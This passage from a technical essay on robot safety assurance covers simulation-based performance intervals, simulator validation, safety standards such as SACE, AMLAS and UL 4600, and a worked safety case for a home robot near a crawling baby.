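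*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators in a way that keeps the result valid however inaccurate they are. Suppose a tester wants to check the claim that a robot succeeds in only half its runs. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim before each real run. A cautious bet multiplies the stake by 1.5 after a success and by 0.5 after a failure. The tester rejects the claim once the stake reaches 20, which here takes eight successes in a row. If simulations suggest a success rate near 95%, the tester can bet more boldly, multiplying the stake by 1.9 after a success and by 0.1 after a failure, so that five successes in a row are enough. The tester repeats this for every possible success rate, and the rates that can't be rejected form the 95% interval. Poor simulators lead to poor bets, which only widen the interval.

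Chen and Weng's intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those from the other valid methods they compared, and 32% narrower with up to 30 real runs. Their data came from a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a wheeled robot with an arm. They had no matching simulator for the last two, so they used artificial probability distributions instead. Part of the improvement must come from the betting method itself, so these averages don't show that simulating a robot narrows the intervals by that much.

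Scoring each trial on a continuous scale, rather than as pass or fail, can further reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case where comparing two systems took 80 trials with pass-or-fail results but 18 with a continuous score. For a delivery robot, the score could be its smallest distance from a person.

None of these methods works well for rare failures. If 100 paired runs contain no real collision, the tester can be 95% confident only that the collision rate is below about 3% per run. A million simulated runs can't lower that limit, because the real collisions may have causes that the simulator lacks. Some formulas give a misleadingly narrow interval here, because a hundred identical results show no variation. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot's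 success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in 500 real trials, while its safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. If the safety rate is a share of trials, only four real trials were unsafe, and the true unsafe rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%.

### Judging the simulator itself

Regulators of automated vehicles already have a procedure for accepting simulated evidence. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, allow it if the manufacturer shows that its simulation tools are credible. The UN's guidelines on assessing automated driving contain a very similar procedure. Both include checks on what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the intended purpose. Approval covers only the uses that the evidence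 supports, so results from a simulator validated only on dry motorways don't count as evidence of safety in snow.

Little of this is specific to cars. The maker of the example robot could apply the same steps to a simulated depth camera:

| Step | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The simulator predicts how far away the camera detects a glass door indoors |
| Management | A record links each result to versions of the simulator, 3D models and camera software |
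| Verification | An object 4 m away shifts by 8 pixels, as the stereo formula requires |
| Sensitivity | Tests show how the detection distance changes with the sun's angle and the type of glass |
| Validation | Simulated and real distances agree within a limit chosen beforehand, on approaches not used for tuning |
| Uncertainty | The maker adds the remaining error to the robot's stopping distance |

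Suppose validation shows that the simulated camera detects the door from up to 20 cm farther away than the real one. The robot needs 0.55 m to stop, so the maker should require detection at 0.75 m or more in simulation. A new camera or a change to its depth software would require repeating at least part of the validation.

The assessor also needs to check whether errors persist from one measurement to the next. *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) tested a system that takes repeated scans until it has enough evidence that a route is safe. Its guarantee assumes independent errors, so it no longer held when the sensor data had a lasting bias. With stronger but independent noise, the system had no collisions and completed 40 of 54 missions. With the lasting bias it completed none, mostly because it stopped to verify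 its route. A system with a fixed number of scans completed 30 missions under the same bias, but collided in seven.

The EU's Machinery Regulation has no comparable procedure for simulators, so the maker of a service robot has to agree the method with its assessor, or choose one itself if no outside assessment is required. Physical test methods for robots are more developed. Chen and Weng, for example, used data from a draft ASTM procedure for pushing over legged robots, but they leave adding their own method to standardised tests for future work.

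### What can a robustness score support?

A robustness score such as retention comes from simulation, but it was designed for comparing software. Its value as evidence depends on the claim:

| Claim | Support from the score | What else the maker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Design A copes better than design B | Good, if the gap is large | Some evidence that the simulator ranks similar designs correctly |
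| The robot is weak in condition X | Good, if results are separate for each condition | A physical test that reproduces the weakness |
| The robot can work up to limit Y | Partial | Severity in physical units, and real tests near the limit |
| Dangerous failures happen at rate Z | None by itself | A validated simulator, paired real runs, and the frequency of each condition |

Among the remedies for ETPNav, distillation outperforms adapters on bad colour images by enough to justify choosing it for that condition. The gap of 0.01 between two of the training methods is too small to justify choosing one over the other, since the warehouse robot's real trials reversed a one-point lead.

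To set limits of use, the maker has to convert the benchmark's severity scale into measurable quantities. Suppose the example robot performs acceptably until motion blur reaches 10 pixels. With a 33-millisecond exposure, it should then turn no faster than about 0.47 radians per second, a little under half the speed that causes 21 pixels of blur. Physical tests near that speed would show whether real blur, combined with the noise present at dusk, is worse than simulated blur.

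Simulated evidence is also stronger for imposing a limit than for lifting one. If a robot repeatedly hits glass shelters in simulation, the operator can reasonably keep it away from them until someone has tested it there. If the simulator is wrong, the robot will only have taken a few longer routes. A good simulated result shouldn't be enough to lift the restriction, because if that result is wrong, the robot could injure someone.

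Turning a score into a rate of harm is much harder. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of clean runs and has a retention of 0.8, so it succeeds in 72% of corrupted ones. If those corruptions affect 2% of its real journeys, it should fail to arrive in 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 28%, or about 10.4% of journeys. This figure may help with planning deliveries, but it doesn't measure harm. To estimate a rate of harmful contacts, the maker would have to count them directly, weight the counts by how often each condition was measured to occur, and correct the total with paired real runs. That can work for fairly common events, such as light contacts in low sun, but a claim about rare ones still needs a long failure-free record on the physical robot.

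## What would a convincing safety case contain?

A convincing safety case connects each hazard to its controls and shows which claims would fail if a given piece of evidence were wrong. For a robot that could hit a crawling baby in a dim room, the most convincing case relies on low speed and a bumper. Good evidence about the camera can then justify a higher speed.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

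A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the robot stops within 5 cm of touching something". Evidence is a record relevant to the claim, such as the results of 500 bumper tests. The argument explains why those results support the claim. An assumption is something the argument takes for granted, such as a dry floor.

Safety engineers call a doubt that could overturn part of the case a defeater. Some defeaters contradict the claim directly, such as a video of the robot taking 9 cm to stop, farther than the case claims. Others concern the evidence, such as an inaccurate tape measure. A third kind concerns the inference from the evidence to the claim. If all 500 tests took place on tiles, the results may be accurate but reveal little about stopping on a rug. Reviewers can easily overlook this last problem because every document in the file is correct.

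Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree, with the broadest claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) splits the top claim into one about operation inside the stated conditions and one about what happens when the machine leaves them. It also attaches separate arguments to key items, such as the list of hazards, to explain why they should be trusted.

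Osborne and Hawkins explain in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that the stated conditions matter so much because an autonomous machine, unlike a traditional one, may have no human operator who can react to the unexpected. Its makers therefore need more confidence that they understood every hazardous situation before it started work.

### Guidance written for other machines

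*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers a single machine-learned component, such as a network that finds people in a picture. Its six stages run from defining the component's role to installing it in the machine, and it focuses on networks that finish learning before release. The safety requirements must cover performance, such as how often the network finds a person, and robustness, such as the range of lighting in which it must do so. The network's requirements can be less demanding if a simpler part of the machine provides a backup, as the example robot's bumper does.

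A home robot's maker would have to change some of the solutions in AMLAS. In one example, a car's pedestrian detector is suitable only for daylight, so the car monitors the light and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. A robot in a dark hallway has no driver to take over. Handover is slow even in a car, where a driver needs around 35 seconds to steady the steering, according to SACE. A robot moving at 0.6 m/s would travel 21 m in that time.

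SACE covers the whole machine in eight stages, and its July 2026 revision mainly changed the verification stage. Several of its examples involve an office robot, and two of them apply directly to a home. The description of the building should include what the walls and doors are made of, because some sensors can't detect transparent ones. It may also need to list children separately from adults, since a collision that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones.

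However, SACE covers only work done before release, and it takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. It also warns that the engineers who judge whether a risk is acceptable are often not the people who bear it (in a family home, these can include a baby).

The UL 4600 standard requires a safety case. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), sets out a general framework and uses light road vehicles as its worked example. It contains long lists of prompts (points for the design team to consider), but no extensive lists for other machines. The third edition added trucks and still covers other products that work without human supervision, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

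UL 4600 covers physical damage to sensors, which is useful in a home with a toddler. According to the scope text in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the standard's requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add to its prompts. The standard also covers maintenance and independent assessment but sets no pass-or-fail criteria, according to The Robot Report. A home robot's maker would therefore have to identify the household hazards and set the pass-or-fail limits.

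ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that come from performance limitations rather than faults. Its users sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the known hazards through better design or tighter limits on use, and look for unknown ones through analysis and testing. A home robot needs its own list of situations, including steam, mirrors and babies under tables. Shahbeigi and colleagues include ISO 21448 among the frameworks that recognise robustness but don't explain how to find the full range of degraded conditions.

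The German rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 is closer to the law on service robots. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes it as addressing autonomous systems under the Machinery Directive, the predecessor of the Machinery Regulation.

### A crawling baby in a dim room

Here is part of a safety case for the example robot, which carries laundry around a family's flat. Every figure in it is invented. The operational design domain is:

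- Places: one level floor with no stairs
- Light: anything from daylight to darkness
- Floors: dry wood, tiles and short carpet
- People: two adults, their visitors and a baby who crawls at up to 0.5 m/s
- Speed: 0.3 m/s normally, and 0.6 m/s when the robot has confirmed that the light and the camera are good enough

SACE describes a hazardous scenario by what the robot is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. Here, the robot is following its planned path through a dim room, a baby is crawling in the way, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. The description leaves out what the robot believes, because a mistaken belief is only one possible cause. The robot might also detect the baby correctly and fail to brake.

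The safety requirement is that the robot must not seriously injure the baby in this scenario. Four parts of the robot share the work:

| Part | What it must do | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Keep the robot at 0.3 m/s or less unless it has permission to go faster | Speed measurements in every mode, including remote control | Somebody may push the robot |
| Bumper | Stop the robot within 5 cm of contact | 3,000 presses at different points and angles, plus force measurements | A hand flat on the floor may pass underneath |
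| Monitor | Refuse permission in dim light or when the camera has degraded | Tests with lamps, shadows and dirty lenses | The baby may be in shadow while the robot is in the light |
| Camera | Above 0.3 m/s, detect the baby from at least 0.6 m away | 300 approaches to a crawling dummy in each condition | Clothes, toys and lighting that nobody tested |

The bumper has 5 cm of soft padding and its own circuit, which starts the brakes within 0.05 seconds. At 0.3 m/s the robot travels 1.5 cm before it brakes and 2.25 cm while braking, just under 4 cm in total, so it stops before the padding is fully compressed. At 0.6 m/s it would travel 12 cm, so the bumper alone is not enough.

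At the higher speed, the robot needs 0.27 m and 0.6 seconds to stop after the camera detects the baby. The baby can crawl 0.30 m towards it in that time. With 0.03 m added for depth error, the camera has to detect the baby from at least 0.6 m away.

A dummy 20 cm wide would cover about 213 pixels at that distance, which is large enough to detect, but a plain sleepsuit on a plain carpet in poor light would make it harder. In an AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector cannot always reach its required 80% accuracy in a single frame, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. If errors were independent, a network that is right 80% of the time would be right 94% of the time with five frames. But it may miss the same sleepsuit in all five. The maker should therefore count each whole approach as one trial, and 300 approaches without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the miss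 rate in that condition is below 1%.

Driving the robot toward the dummy with a smeared, misted or scratched lens tests whether the camera still detects the dummy, and whether the monitor withdraws permission to travel at 0.6 m/s before the camera starts missing it. Simulated robustness scores can help the maker choose which conditions to test, but the evidence for both claims comes from the physical runs.

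The monitor has to react early because it measures the light only indirectly. SACE describes a car that uses its windscreen-wiper sensor to detect whether rain exceeds a set limit. This is acceptable because the wipers switch to their fast setting before the rain reaches that limit. Similarly, if the camera passes its tests down to 50 lux, the monitor could let the robot speed up only at 100 lux or more. The monitor could also wait for ten seconds of steady light, so that a flickering television doesn't make the robot switch back and forth between speeds.

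### What happens if the camera evidence is withdrawn?

If the maker discovers that it ran all the camera tests with the wrong software version, the claim that the camera detects the baby from 0.6 m away has no support, so the robot may no longer travel at 0.6 m/s. The claims about the bumper and the speed limit are unaffected, so the robot can keep working at 0.3 m/s.

If the robot instead normally travelled at 0.6 m/s and slowed down only when the camera detected somebody, losing the camera evidence would leave the claim that the baby is safe unsupported. The two designs have the same parts and might behave identically on most days, so a demonstration would not reveal the difference.

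The bumper evidence matters more, because nothing else in the case covers the 25 cm directly in front of the robot, where the camera can't measure distance and a baby may be sitting when the robot sets off.

The safety case must also cover conditions that make two parts fail at once. Suppose tests in an evenly lit room show that the monitor wrongly allows the higher speed in one dim encounter out of 1,000, and that the camera then misses the baby one time in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one fast collision in 10,000 encounters. But in a real flat, the baby may be in the shadow of a table while a lamp shines on the robot. Suppose this happens in one encounter out of 100. If the monitor allows the higher speed in half of those encounters, and the camera then misses the baby half the time, the rate of fast collisions is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400. That is 25 times the original estimate,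 even though both test results were correct.

The simplest remedy is to limit the robot to 0.3 m/s everywhere until the baby is older. A 10 m trip would then take 33 seconds instead of 17. The stop function may also need only performance level c instead of e if the gearing makes a higher speed impossible and the force measurements show that contact at 0.3 m/s causes only slight injuries.

Some doubt remains even then, because force limits for adult workers can't simply be applied to a baby's head. The robot could also press the baby against a sofa, so the maker has to measure the force on a test dummy both when it is free to move and when it is trapped. If the robot carries hot drinks, the safety case needs a separate argument about spills.

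### Choosing which degraded conditions to test

Shahbeigi and colleagues offer a systematic way to choose the conditions for a vehicle's camera. They start with 22 causes of degradation in the five groups described earlier and give each two or three states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. They then combine the states within each group and remove contradictory combinations, which leaves grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, or 252 in total.

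Each situation becomes part of a requirement. AMLAS lists performance and robustness requirements separately, but Shahbeigi and colleagues argue for combining them. For the example robot, a combined requirement could read: "Above 0.3 m/s, the camera shall detect a crawling baby from at least 0.6 m away in every listed condition." This is clearer than a general demand for robustness because a tester can check each listed condition.

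The five grids do not cover combinations between groups. Low light is in the environment grid and scratches are in the usage grid, so no grid contains a scratched lens in a dim room, which could be one of the most dangerous combinations for the baby. Combining all five grids would produce about 80.6 million situations, which would take 153 years to test at one a minute. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical situations to future work.

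One compromise is to test each degraded state alone and then every pair. The 22 causes have 30 degraded states, which form 427 pairs. With 300 approaches per pair and one approach a minute, testing the pairs would take 89 days of continuous running. The maker could first screen the pairs in simulation and then test the ten worst on the robot, which would take 50 hours. This can still miss a failure that occurs only when three causes combine, or one that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

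The list needs changes for a home. The maker can remove windscreen distortion and add greasy fingerprints, steam and a blanket hanging over the lens. It also has to add reflections that create ghost objects, late or dropped frames, and problems that affect only depth data, such as those caused by blank walls.

Nobody can prove that such a list is complete. SACE acknowledges that a complex, open environment cannot be specified exhaustively, and suggests checking the list against data from machines in use. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert panel took a similar view and recommended combining several kinds of evidence, such as tests, operating data, runtime monitoring and clear limits on use.

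Operating data can at least give an idea of how much is missing. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If the robots have logged 5,000 episodes of degradation and ten kinds have occurred only once, that chance is about 10/5,000, or one in 500. The estimate covers only episodes that somebody or something noticed, so it leaves out a case where the camera misses a baby in the shadow of a table and the robot happens to turn away.

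This is another reason to rely on the bumper, which works the same way whatever has happened to the camera. The safety case therefore needs a complete list of camera problems to justify travelling at 0.6 m/s, but not at 0.3 m/s.

### Updates, wear and withdrawal

*ACCESS* (2024), which presents a method for developing critical systems around an evolving safety case, argues that some safety assurance has to move from development to the period of use. For a home robot, this means keeping a record of which evidence each change invalidates:

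| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that still stands |
|---|---|---|
| New person-detection network | Camera approaches and reaction time | Bumper and speed limit |
| New exposure setting | Camera approaches and the monitor's light limit | Bumper and speed limit |
| New tyres | All stopping distances and the speed limit | Detection distance |
| New bumper padding | Force and stopping tests | Camera and monitor |

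Changing the camera would also invalidate most of the camera evidence, even if the new camera is better on paper. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on simulated images 1,080 pixels high will fail if the real camera provides only 800 by 600 pixels. They also report that regulators and business customers now ask how companies control updates.

Before releasing a new network, the maker can run it in the background while the old one remains in control. AMLAS calls this a shadow deployment. Engineers can then look at every case in which the old network detected a person and the new one didn't. Doing this in a family home requires the parents' consent, because the images may show their children. Comparing the two networks can't reveal people whom both missed.

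Lenses and sensors change over time, even if the software doesn't. The charging dock could carry a printed pattern lit by a lamp of fixed brightness. Each time the robot leaves the dock, it would measure the pattern's contrast and compare the camera's distance reading with the distance its wheels have travelled. A one-pixel drift would change the reading at 1 m by about 3 cm. That hardly matters for detecting the baby from 0.6 m away, but a loss of contrast might matter. If contrast fell below a limit set by the lens tests, the robot would not be allowed to travel at 0.6 m/s until someone cleaned or replaced the lens.

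The legal duties mostly concern serious harm, so the maker also needs reports of near misses. The robot could record its speed, the light level and a few seconds of depth data at every unexpected contact, without keeping a colour picture of the home. The maker can then compare these contacts with the predictions in the safety case.

Suppose 1,000 robots each work for an hour a day, or 30,000 hours a month in total, and the case predicts no more than one contact with a person above 0.3 m/s per 100,000 hours. The maker should then expect at most 0.3 such contacts a month. If that rate is correct, the chance of two or more in one month is about 3.7%. The maker could decide before release on these responses:

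- After one fast contact, engineers investigate the robot and its data.
- After two in a month, every robot stays at 0.3 m/s until they have found the cause.
- After a serious injury, or any sign that the bumper or speed limit has failed, the robots stay on their docks.
- If the maker stops providing safety updates, the robots permanently lose the higher speed.

Even if the prediction is right, the second rule would slow the fleet unnecessarily in about one year out of three. That is reasonable when the slow mode adds 16 seconds to a 10 m trip. It would be harder to justify if the company could respond only by withdrawing every robot, so having a slow mode also makes it easier to act early.

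### Are safety cases worth the effort?

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four criticisms by researchers and practitioners. Safety cases come with too little guidance on building a good argument, they tend to suffer from confirmation bias, their value depends on the regulatory culture, and they express uncertainty poorly. SACE and AMLAS have since provided more guidance, but confirmation bias is a harder problem because a team that sets out to show that its robot is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is.

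In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work on the safety case.

The usual reply is to give somebody the job of finding faults. For the example robot, a separate team could list the doubts before the tests start, and the maker could fix the pass limits in advance and publish failed tests as well as successful ones. The reviewers should also be free to run their own tests. Someone who had spent an hour in a real flat might have thought of the baby under the table. These measures reduce the bias but can't remove it, because the maker usually still chooses and pays the reviewers.

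Cost is the other common objection. The current edition of UL 4600, UL (2023), is 291 pages long, and a small company may struggle to write a case that meets it or to find an assessor who can review one. But makers of cars and aircraft are not the only companies asked for safety cases. The US Food and Drug Administration also asks for them from manufacturers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. The size of the case also depends on the robot's design. For this hazard, a robot that never exceeds 0.3 m/s needs no evidence that its camera can detect a baby, which removes the most expensive tests.

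Aviation bodies have differed in how much they emphasise safety cases, also called assurance cases. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* quotes a NASA report that considers them the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems. It also notes that the European aviation safety agency's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention them at the time.

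### What should a company publish?

*ACCESS* includes a case study of an underwater robot that covers the robot's safety requirements, the safety arguments, and a formal model of the safety controller with mathematical checks. An outside engineer can examine a published safety case like this and disagree with a particular step. A home or delivery robot would also need test results for its cameras, since a proof about the controller doesn't show that the controller receives correct information.

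Certificates usually disclose less. The ones described earlier for SICK's 3D camera and Sonair's ultrasonic sensor cover the sensor's reliability, and a buyer needs other documents to learn where the sensor works. SICK is unusually open about those limits in its manual. But a robot with a certified sensor may still have brakes that are too weak or a planner that ignores the sensor's output.

A company could publish a useful summary without giving away its software. The summary would state where the robot may work, which hazards the company considered, what each safety function must do, and how many tests and failures there were in each condition. It would also give the software version and explain what would make the company slow the robot down or withdraw it. For the family in the example, the most useful entry would be how many times the robot approached a crawling dummy in dim light and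 how many times it touched the dummy.
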